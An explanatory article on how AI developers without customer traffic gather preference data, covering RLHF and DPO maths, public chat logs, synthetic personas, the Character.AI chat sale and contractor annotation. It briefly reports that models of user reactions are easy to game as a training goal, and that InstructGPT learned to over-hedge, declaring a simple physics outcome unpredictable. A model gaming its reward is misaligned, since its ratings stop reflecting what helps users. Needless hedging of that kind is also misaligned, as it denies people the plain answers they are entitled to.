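# How a developer without customers gets human preference data to align its models

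## Preference data and what customers normally supply

A developer first trains a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. The developer then trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests, a stage called post-training. Part of post-training uses examples of good answers. Another part uses comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones picked. A collection of these comparisons is called preference data, and the best-known way of using it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

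Developers rely on comparisons because nobody knows how to write good behaviour as a formula that a computer could optimise. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models.

A company with a popular chatbot can get much of its preference data from its customers, who write the requests and sometimes also judge the responses. A start-up that hasn't released its first product, a university consortium, or a non-profit that publishes its models for others to run has to get this data some other way.

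### The three parts of a record

Suppose the prompt is "Is ibuprofen safe to take with blood pressure tablets?" One candidate answer explains the possible interaction and asks which tablets the person takes. The other declines to comment and recommends seeing a doctor. A human rater prefers the first. The record consists of the prompt, the two answers and the rater's judgment, and a training set contains many thousands of such records.

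The parts can come from different sources. The prompt may come from a customer, a contractor or another AI model. The answers usually come from the model in training. The judgment may come from a customer, a contractor, an AI judge (a language model that compares answers) or a mechanical check, such as whether a sum is right. Each part separately affects what the model learns. A cautious hospital lawyer might have preferred the second answer, and a model trained on many such judgments would learn to decline medical questions. If both candidates had declined, no judge could have rewarded an explanation. If nobody had included medical questions, the model would respond to them based on habits learned from other topics.

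The preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative shown. Lambert notes that a model can still learn from a well-judged pair in which both answers are wrong. Some developers also ask judges how much better one answer is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or on an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. They still commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training, which discards how strongly the judge preferred one answer.

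Developers also want the candidate answers to come from the model they are training, or from a close relative of it. Models differ in their phrasing and errors, so pairs written by an unrelated model are less useful for correcting this one. A developer with customers can collect new pairs from the answers each new version gives them. A public dataset from two years ago contains only answers from older models.

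### From judgments to training

To learn from such records, a developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score s and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives A an 82% chance.

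Lambert describes fitting the scores by computing a penalty for each record and adjusting the scores to make the average penalty small. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the judge's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the judge picks A and 1.70 if the judge picks B, so unexpected choices affect the scores much more than expected ones.

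The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so a high score never means that an answer is good in any absolute sense. The formula also doesn't account for who is judging. If 70% of judges choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85, whether every judge is unsure or 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. When two groups of people want different things from a model, a single set of scores reflects the groups' relative sizes but doesn't show that there were two groups.

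A reward model provides these scores for answers that nobody has judged. The developer takes a language model, attaches a small layer that outputs a single number, and trains the combined model on the records with the penalty just described. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A modest number of human judgments can therefore guide training on far more answers, provided the reward model predicts the judges' preferences reasonably well for answers they never saw.

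Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It uses an algebraic fact, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives. Suppose training aims for high reward while a constant β controls how closely the model must stay to a fixed earlier copy of itself, the reference model. Then the best possible model implies a score for every answer, namely

s(answer) = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model),

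plus a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. A developer can put this expression straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the model on the pairs. At the outset the model and its reference are identical, every score is zero and every pair stands at 50%; training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

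*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than existing RLHF with almost no tuning. This helps a small team, particularly because a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can spoil the training that follows, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The 2023 paper left open whether a DPO-trained model handles requests unlike those in its training pairs as well as a model trained with an explicit reward model does. That question is especially important for a developer that has had to guess what its future users will request.

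### What traffic brings in

Usage data is what a developer learns from its users' requests, ratings, edits, complaints and return visits. It includes several kinds of information that are useful to distinguish.

The most basic thing customers supply is the real mix of requests. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe end users who include students doing homework, professionals drafting reports, and people looking for companionship or help with their mental health. A team without customers could list those groups, but it would have much more trouble guessing their proportions or how a worried person words a question.

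Customers also judge answers, and they have a stake in them because they wanted them for a purpose. Some products show two answers and ask which is better, and many have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared new users' first-day reactions to its assistant, Meta AI, with whether those users were still active between eight and fourteen days after they started. A thumbs-up rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and a thumbs-down rate ten points higher with 7% lower odds. The "love" reaction had the strongest positive link of the three. The analysis controlled for how heavily people used the assistant on the first day, but the result is still a correlation, and retention doesn't measure how well the assistant served its users.

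Users also give feedback without pressing a rating button. They may copy an answer into a document, or ask for a clarification that the first reply should have contained. These signs are plentiful but hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying as a sign that the user both liked the answer and bothered to act on it, so not copying an answer does not mean disliking it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages in two large collections of chatbot conversations. Training on the content of that feedback improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Meta has plenty of traffic, but according to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), its engineers found models of user reactions too easy to game as a direct training goal and use them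 to help rank candidate answers instead.

Customers also supply evidence of what happened after the conversation. A customer may thank a shopping assistant and buy nothing, or buy something and return it a week later. Someone comparing two answers on a screen cannot supply this evidence, however careful they are. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users' reactions, proposes returned items and cancelled bookings as a future source of training signal, because they can expose mistakes that the user could not see during the conversation. It is unknown whether this works over long periods.

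Customer traffic also reveals failures early. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a November 2025 interview that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it, and only to a small degree because engineers thought hard about safety beforehand. The analogy is loose, but it fits preference data quite well. Preference comparisons can correct a fault only if at least one of the prompts brings it out, and many users together try things that the developer did not think of.

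A developer can have some of what customers normally supply and lack the rest, so a remedy for one shortage may do nothing for the others. Contractors give judgments, but they have no use for the answers they judge and rarely learn how those answers turned out. A public log of someone else's chatbot contains real requests, but they come from that chatbot's users, and the log doesn't show what those users did next. A trial with one hospital might yield excellent evidence about outcomes, but only on a very narrow set of questions.

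### Developers without traffic

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has none of the preference data that customers normally supply. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) by the forecasting firm FutureSearch. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI had neither a product nor revenue when the chipmaker Nvidia invested in July 2026. The companies' joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) described SSI as a laboratory with "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. A month later, Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that one of SSI's investors claimed a first model would appear within days, but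 none did. FutureSearch (2026) found that, as of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, programming interface, paper or demonstration, and put the chance of any release or announcement before the new year at 5%.

SSI's lack of customers is partly deliberate. Sutskever told Patel that staying out of the market lets a laboratory avoid the trade-offs that competition forces on it. In the same interview, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI incrementally, and that even a company heading straight for superintelligence would release it gradually and let it learn on the job. Under that plan, SSI would eventually get usage data, but only after the model had acquired its first values. Sutskever suggested care for sentient life as one candidate for those values, which is a goal chosen by a founder rather than derived from users' ratings. SSI has published no paper, so outsiders cannot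 tell what judgments it trains on or whether it uses preference data at all.

The Swiss AI Initiative is in a different position, because people do use its models. This public research programme released the first Apertus models in September 2025 and made their weights, the numbers that training produces, free for anyone to download. A year later the models had passed four million downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* None of these downloads sends users' conversations back to the initiative.

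The developers of Apertus do not see users' prompts because they do not serve the model. Some users download the weights and run the model with standard software on their own computers, where the prompts and answers stay. The weights are only numbers and cannot send anything back to Switzerland. Other users reach Apertus through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Swisscom, which receives their prompts. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, makes this point in his slide presentation *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* as a reason for countries to run their own models: "whoever serves the model sees every query you send it".

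A download count doesn't show how many people use a model, because one copy may serve a whole public administration and another may never be used. The project's community lead told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions, which implies that he has no special means of learning about them. One adopter is the canton of Ticino, whose migration office handles personal documents in several languages and needs strong guarantees of data protection. Users like these choose an open model partly so that nobody outside sees their requests, and the developer would remove that reason if it collected them.

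The Swiss team behind Apertus can still hear about some failures. Within weeks of the launch, users were publicly calling the model "unusable", and the Zurich agency Liip later tested it in a search tool for citizens and found that its answers strayed too far from the available sources. But the team has no record of the ordinary conversations in which the model did well.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that publishes the Olmo models with their training data and code, falls between developers with customers and those without. Its public demonstration site has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which Lambert shows as an example of how to collect feedback. Many visitors, though, presumably come to try the model out and not to get their work done. A developer that publishes weights can still see how people use its models if it also runs its own service. Meta, for example,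 has released weights for its Llama models and sees the conversations people have on Meta AI.

### Better according to whom, and on which requests?

A developer without customers can still build a dataset of prompts, answers and judgments. It may look just like one built from customers' choices, and training methods process it in the same way. The two datasets differ in who chose the better answer and which requests they were judging answers to.

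The first of these is easy to misread even when people do the judging. Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" used to train a model, but a project manager or the client who ordered the data often chooses which values to favour. A contractor following a ten-page guide to good answers is partly reporting the views of whoever wrote the guide. An AI judge's verdict also depends on how another company trained the judge. The Swiss team used several open models as judges to apply a written charter without direct human feedback.

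The second question matters because prompts determine where the judges' opinions have any effect. If the dataset contains only coding problems, a panel with excellent judgment on medical questions has no influence on how the model answers those questions. This question is easier to overlook than the first because prompts seem neutral.

Lambert reports that many new teams avoid collecting human judgments and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead. A team that downloads a reward model accepts someone else's answers to both questions, often without a full account of what those answers were. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

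## Collecting prompts when nobody is using the model

Judges influence a model mainly on the questions they see, so a developer has to choose its prompts before it pays anyone to compare answers. The number of prompts on each topic matters as well as the range of topics, because a topic's influence on the model is roughly proportional to its share of the prompts. If 60% of the prompts ask for fiction and 0.5% ask about medicines, fiction has about 120 times the influence, regardless of which topic the developer considers more important.

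An early experiment at OpenAI gives some idea of how much a bad choice of prompts can hurt a model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3, a model built to continue text, on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. They compared these with a version trained to imitate contractors' answers, mostly to prompts the contractors had made up. On requests from OpenAI's customers, judges preferred the FLAN version to the contractor-trained one only 30% of the time, and the T0 version only 27%. The contractors' answers probably helped as well as their prompts, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of prompts alone.

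Prompts don't have to cover everything, though. The same researchers tried examples by hand and found that InstructGPT, their final model, could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although at least 96% of its training data was in English. These examples don't establish whether the model would answer a Portuguese question about debt as carefully as an English one.

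### Asking contractors to imagine users

OpenAI already had customers when it began work on InstructGPT, but they didn't often write the plain instructions it needed. They had learned to give GPT-3 text to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stopped after the second name.

It therefore asked its contractors to write prompts of three kinds:

- Plain prompts could describe any task, as long as the collection as a whole stayed varied.
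- Few-shot prompts contained an instruction and several worked examples, for instance a request to identify the sentiment of a tweet, followed by tweets marked positive or negative.
- User-based prompts started from the plans that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. A separate contractor first turned the applications into vague descriptions of tasks, to keep the applicants anonymous.

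OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it for testing in early 2021. It could then collect instructions from real users through the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Each time users switched to an InstructGPT model, a pop-up warned them that OpenAI might train on their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues left out prompts from customers who had built the models into their own products, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground.

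The invented prompts mattered most at the start. Contractors wrote 89% of the training prompts for the example answers, 20% for the reward model and none for the final reinforcement learning.

Contractors and customers wrote quite different prompts. The median contractor prompt was 324 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the median customer prompt was 67. Much of the difference probably comes from the few-shot format, which packs several examples into each prompt. OpenAI also made several training prompts from each few-shot instruction by changing which examples it showed, so the contractors' 11,295 prompts contained a smaller number of separate ideas. Customers most often asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement (46% of their prompts), followed by open questions (12%) and brainstorming (11%). Sorting text into categories and extracting facts from it, both favourites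 of academic researchers, together made up just over 5%.

Customers also seem to have raised more sensitive subjects. The reward model's training prompts came mostly from customers, and about 6.9% had sensitive content, compared with 0.9% of the mostly contractor-written prompts used for example answers. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed its labelling categories during the project. The difference is plausible, though, since someone inventing tasks for an employer has little reason to write about an affair or a drinking problem. Contractors also tend to know what they are asking for, while real users sent prompts like "start with where", which a model needs some practice handling.

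A start-up can copy most of this procedure before it has a model to offer. It can open a waiting list that asks people what they would use the model for, which costs almost nothing. The people who join are more eager than the average eventual user, but their plans are still better evidence of what users will want than a contractor's guess.

### Borrowing conversations from other chatbots

A developer without users can take prompts from the large logs of real chatbot conversations that researchers have published. The two best known are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both come from services that attracted users by offering free access to models.

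For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put a free chatbot on Hugging Face and paid for the OpenAI models behind it. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept an agreement about collecting, using and sharing their transcripts, then confirm their consent. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team gathered about a million conversations from more than 200,000 IP addresses.

About 22% of these conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, which probably explains why so many people there used a free substitute. English accounted for 53% of the exchanges, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. In a sample of English prompts, about 62% asked for creative writing or help with writing, and only about 7% concerned code. Automatic filters marked more than a tenth of users' messages as toxic, and the promise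 of anonymity may have attracted some of the people who wrote them.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* in about five months, using 25 models. Their website hosted a demo of an open model called Vicuna and the Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors accepted terms of use that allowed the team to release what they typed. They wrote in more than 150 languages, though mostly in English, and the published data doesn't show which countries they were in. Questions about software were especially common. The team warned that most visitors were probably hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, and that the log contains many repeated and low-quality prompts. Some prompts, such as riddles typed to test which model is cleverer, are also unlike what office workers usually ask an assistant.

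Developers have kept using both logs. In 2024, NVIDIA mixed prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M with machine-written ones to make preference data for its Nemotron-4 model. That same year, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues included 100,000 WildChat conversations among the roughly 940,000 training examples for Ai2's *Tulu 3*. Ai2 used WildChat again for Olmo 3, released in November 2025.

The age of the logs is becoming a problem. People in 2023 asked for what they thought a chatbot could do at the time, such as write a poem or a short Python function, rather than do a day's work on a large program. Ai2 published a bigger and more recent version of WildChat in 2025, which helps, but any public log will lag behind what people currently ask.

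A developer usually wants only the questions from such a log, since the answers come from someone else's model. OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of its models' output to build competing models. Some consent problems remain even if the developer discards the answers. Both teams removed personal details automatically, which misses some. Once many people have downloaded a dataset, nobody can effectively withdraw a conversation from it.

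### Working backwards from published writing

Public logs contain little about many specialised subjects. For these, a team can find existing texts on the subject and work out what question each one would answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents PUGC, a method that uses this idea to make complete preference records.

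Suppose someone posts that a cast-iron pan is the best way to cook a steak, because a grill never gives the same even crust. A language model reads the post and writes a question a reader might have had, such as whether to use a grill, a pan or an oven. The same model then checks whether the post contains enough information to answer the question, and the developer discards the question if it doesn't. The model in training writes several answers, and another model scores them using the post as a reference. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. The post itself isn't part of the pair, but an answer recommending cast iron will tend to score higher than one recommending the grill.

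The researchers used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on data made from 60,000 texts. For comparison, they trained the same model on answers to 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using the same scoring model but no reference texts. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers to 805 test questions with its own answers, and the researchers corrected the results for its bias toward long answers. The PUGC model won 35.9% of the time and the UltraFeedback model 26.6%. The gain shrank to two percentage points with a less polished starting model.

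The PUGC model had both different questions and a better-informed scoring model, so this experiment can't separate their effects. A smaller test suggests that letting the scoring model see the source text matters a good deal. On 202 pairs of answers, it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 66% of the time with the text and 55% without it. However, agreement with another AI model is a weak substitute for agreement with people, and GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge in the main test.

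The most useful result for a developer with a narrow purpose comes from Tan and colleagues' comparison of two models, one trained on reviews from the website Goodreads and the other on general text. On questions about books, the Goodreads model won 26% of the comparisons, lost 19% and tied the rest. A legal charity could try the same with its old advice leaflets. The quality of the texts hardly mattered in a separate test, while increasing their number from 3,200 to 25,600 raised the win rate from about 20% to about 31%.

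The method works best when the writer of a post knows something that others would want to learn. On a question of taste or morals, it turns one person's opinion into the standard for a good answer. This is harmless if the post is about steak, but if it is about how strictly to raise children, the model learns to favor the writer's view, and people who publish their views on child-rearing are not a random sample of parents. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people whose writing ends up in collections of web text neither agreed to its use nor know about it.

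The name "user-generated content" is also slightly inaccurate, because the 60,000 texts included computer code and existing instruction data as well as web pages and question-and-answer forums. They came from several parts of Dolma, a public collection for training language models.

### Inventing the people who ask

A developer can also have a language model write the prompts. A model simply asked for a thousand questions tends to produce the same few dozen with small changes. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this by telling the model who would be asking each question.

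PersonaHub is a collection of short character descriptions, or personas. A model wrote them by reading web pages and describing the sort of person who might read, write or enjoy each one. A page about infant feeding, for example, might lead it to describe a paediatric nurse. The model then described people connected with that person, such as a patient or a colleague, which added groups who write little online. Removing near-duplicates left about a billion personas. To get a prompt, a developer picks a persona and asks a model what this person would want from an assistant. Ai2 used personas from the collection to write mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts for Tulu 3.

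A large set of personas produces fewer kinds of question than its size suggests. In *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found that persona-based prompts had a significantly less varied vocabulary than prompts written by people. When they used personas to vary a model's answers, adding a persona increased variety, but making it more detailed added very little. Most of the apparent diversity in a set of personas comes from that detail, so a nurse in Lyon and a nurse in Leeds may still ask for the same meal plan in similar English.

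For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA's engineers also compared real and synthetic prompts by giving both to the same open model and scoring its answers for helpfulness. The answers averaged 3.24 on the synthetic prompts and 3.04 on real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which the engineers took as a sign that real prompts are harder.

Personas are most useful for filling a gap the developer already knows about. For example, a team with no prompts from farmers can use personas to generate ten thousand within a day. These prompts will reflect how a language model portrays farmers, so it would be sensible to show a hundred of them to actual farmers before using the rest.

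### Buying a failed company's chats

Conversations also change hands when a chatbot company fails. Character.AI, whose users talk with fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). According to a court filing, it had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on the service (cited in Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026). The assets for sale included its models, training datasets and users' private conversations (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026).

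It was unclear whether users had agreed to such a sale. A chatbot on the service told people who asked that it would share nothing without their explicit permission. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the written privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought it might allow the company to sell at least some chat histories, but the policy also included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Oregon's attorney general then secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

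The first firm offer for Character.AI's platform was $10 million, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract of 16 November, which required a court order approving the transfer of users' chats without anyone's further consent and protecting the buyer from claims over past conversations. Character.AI's promises in the contract about consent and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy after that point.

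On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. Some of the chats dealt with self-harm or eating disorders, and users had confided in characters posing as therapists and doctors. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could have resold the chats and ignored requests to delete data. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms and the bidder, and argued that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

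They got part of what they wanted. Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash came to $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer will receive adults' chats so that those users can keep using the service, but no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. The court has not yet approved the deal and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

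The price is less than $2 for each remaining American account, including the brand, the apps and the models. That would hardly pay a contractor to write one good prompt. The chats would still be a poor purchase for most developers, because they are largely role-play with invented characters and would be of little use for training an office assistant. A later ruling on consent could also create legal problems for every model trained on them. Jones raises a similar doubt about Character.AI's own models, which may derive from data that the company had no right to collect.

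A developer that licenses prompts from a company still in operation can avoid some of these problems by asking what users saw when they agreed. OpenAI's pop-up listed training as a purpose, and WildChat's agreement covered sharing. A general privacy policy that permits "business transfers" is much weaker evidence that users expected another company to train on their messages. The contract should also settle what happens when a user asks for deletion after training has begun, because removing a record's effect from a model is much harder than removing the record from a dataset.

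### Mixing the sources

None of these sources matches the requests that a new model will receive, so a developer has to combine them and correct the proportions. Suppose a non-profit is preparing an assistant for town halls in several countries. It first removes near-duplicates and limits how many prompts any one person can contribute. OpenAI set its limit at about 200 per organisation. The non-profit then labels each prompt by task, language and how badly a poor answer could hurt someone. A language model can do most of the labelling if people check a sample.

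Next, the developer sets a target share for each group. Interviews with the town halls give a first estimate of how often each kind of request will come up. The developer should then raise the share of high-stakes requests well above that estimate, since a wrong answer about a benefits deadline does more damage than a dull poem. This is a value judgment, so the developer should write down its reasons.

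The table uses invented numbers. The non-profit has 100,000 prompts and can afford judgments on 20,000.

| Group | Prompts available | Random draw | Target share | Reweighted draw | Still to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction and role-play, English | 50,000 | 10,000 | 15% | 3,000 | 0 |
| Code, English | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 0 |
| Everyday questions and letters, English | 24,000 | 4,800 | 25% | 5,000 | 0 |
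| Everyday questions and letters, other languages | 5,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 5,000 | 0 |
| Health, law and money, any language | 1,000 | 200 | 15% | 3,000 | 2,000 |

A random draw would spend half the budget on fiction and 1% on high-stakes questions, the ones most likely to hurt someone. Reweighting fixes the proportions but uses up every prompt in other languages and leaves the high-stakes group 2,000 short. To fill that gap, the non-profit would do better to pay welfare advisers and nurses to write new prompts from cases they remember, with the personal details changed, than to use each of the thousand existing prompts three times. With that much repetition, the model would learn the peculiarities of those prompts.

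If it already had judgments on all 100,000 prompts, it could keep them and multiply each record's penalty by a weight instead:

w = target share / share of the pool.

Fiction gets a weight of 15/50 = 0.3 and the high-stakes group 15/1 = 15. Survey statisticians use a formula by Leslie Kish to estimate what such unequal weights cost:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

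The weighted set is roughly as informative as 25,000 prompts drawn in the right proportions from the start, because any result from it depends heavily on a few records with large weights.

Each group should include prompts from more than one source. If all the medical questions come from personas and all the casual ones from WildChat, the model can learn to answer carefully only when a question is written in neat, complete sentences. It would then answer too casually when a frightened person types a messy medical question on a phone.

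The non-profit should set aside some prompts for testing, from people and sources that contribute nothing to training. OpenAI did this by dividing its prompts by organisation, so that no customer's prompts were used for both training and testing.

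## Paying contractors to compare answers

Once its prompts are ready, a developer usually hires contractors, directly or through a vendor, to judge the answers. The developer recruits and screens them, writes guidelines, collects their comparisons, measures how often they agree and audits the results. Most of these steps help control quality, and they also affect whose preferences the model learns.

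Three projects have published enough detail to show how this works. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, which it described in 2022. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, with a profile of each. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, for which Meta collected judgments in 2025 from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

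### Recruiting and screening

A start-up that goes to a vendor may have to wait. Lambert says vendors can organise only a limited number of people at once and tend to favour large or famous customers. Customers have to book popular subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A fairly small contract costs about $500,000, and some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal action. The standard terms also often forbid publishing the data, which may be a problem for a non-profit.

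Recruiting people directly can cost far less. Kirk's team used Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That comes to about £16,000 in wages for 68,371 ratings. The price was low partly because participants gave their own opinions and needed little training.

People who sign up for such work are an unusual sample of the public. Outside Britain and the United States, most of Prolific's workers live in Europe or North America, so the PRISM team set up 33 national studies with quotas. It also recruited British and American samples that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The participants overall were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

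Meta had similar trouble with a much larger budget. It asked its vendor to recruit annotators who matched the people who use generative AI in each country, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the auditors wanted explanations they could read. After a second round of hiring, the team could select 2,215 people roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but it gave up on balancing education.

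OpenAI screened applicants by testing whether they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement on each. It also graded their written answers to delicate questions. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked applicants for which groups they felt able to recognise sensitive topics.

Testing whether applicants agree with the researchers is a good way to find careless ones, but it also rejects careful applicants who have different opinions. A developer that wants its raters' own opinions should screen them with questions that have clear answers, such as which of two replies is on topic.

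### Whose opinion the guidelines ask for

Suppose the prompt is "My brother wants to borrow money for the third time. Should I lend it?" Answer 1 stresses what family members owe each other and suggests lending an amount the user can afford to lose. Answer 2 suggests refusing and explains how to do it kindly. Which answer the raters choose depends heavily on the developer's instructions.

OpenAI gave its contractors a rubric, a set of criteria for judging answers. It told them to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, explained each word at length, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Raters are supposed to follow the rubric over their own preferences, so if it favours answers that encourage independence, a rater who would happily lend the money should still choose answer 2. The resulting data reflects the developer's values as the raters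 understood them. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

A rubric can also have unintended effects. OpenAI asked contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and its researchers suspected that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

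Community Alignment instead instructed annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company might value. PRISM likewise gave no definition of a good answer. Under these instructions, a rater who would lend the money chooses answer 1, and the record reflects the rater's values. The developer still has a lot of influence, because it decides whom to hire and which prompts and answers they see.

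Neither approach suits every question. A wrong dose of ibuprofen is wrong even if most raters like the answer, so medical facts need a rubric and probably a qualified rater. A rubric is harder to justify for questions about loans between brothers. Kirk and colleagues found a similar division when they asked participants to rate how much various qualities in a model mattered, from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and those ratings varied widely.

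A developer can use both approaches if it records which instructions the raters had for each judgment. Otherwise, when 60% of raters choose answer 2, nobody will know whether they liked it or thought it fitted the rubric.

Asking people what they want from a model may not be a good substitute for having them compare answers. The preferences that PRISM's participants stated in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for choosing particular answers. The researchers suggest that the conversations, models or task design may explain some of this difference.

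### Collecting the comparisons

OpenAI asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time. This is efficient because a ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs. But one person made all 36 judgments in one sitting, so they provide much less information than 36 separate opinions. When OpenAI shuffled such pairs together as if they were independent, its reward model overfitted, learning the peculiarities of the training data. OpenAI solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

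PRISM's participants rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which also recorded how strongly they felt. Community Alignment asked people to choose the best of four answers. Many also explained their choices, which helps a developer tell whether someone chose an answer for its advice or just because it was shorter.

Vendors usually deliver comparisons in weekly batches. In Lambert's example of a six-week contract, the first weeks are for correcting misunderstandings, and the customer throws away more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the comparisons should be visibly improving the model. This schedule only works if the developer can train and test a new version within days. A team that can't will spend the last weeks paying people to compare answers from a model it doesn't trust. A first-time buyer would do well to run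 the whole process on a few hundred comparisons before signing a large contract.

### When the answers are too alike

Raters can't reward an answer that nobody shows them, so even a perfectly representative group may leave some preferences unrecorded.

Zhang and colleagues investigated how often this happens. They recruited 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, and showed each person 20 of 60 everyday prompts. Participants chose among four answers. Three differed in the values they expressed, and the fourth was the standard answer from Meta's Llama model.

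Most of the prompts tested one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to "secular-rational" ones. The other runs from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as personal autonomy and tolerance.

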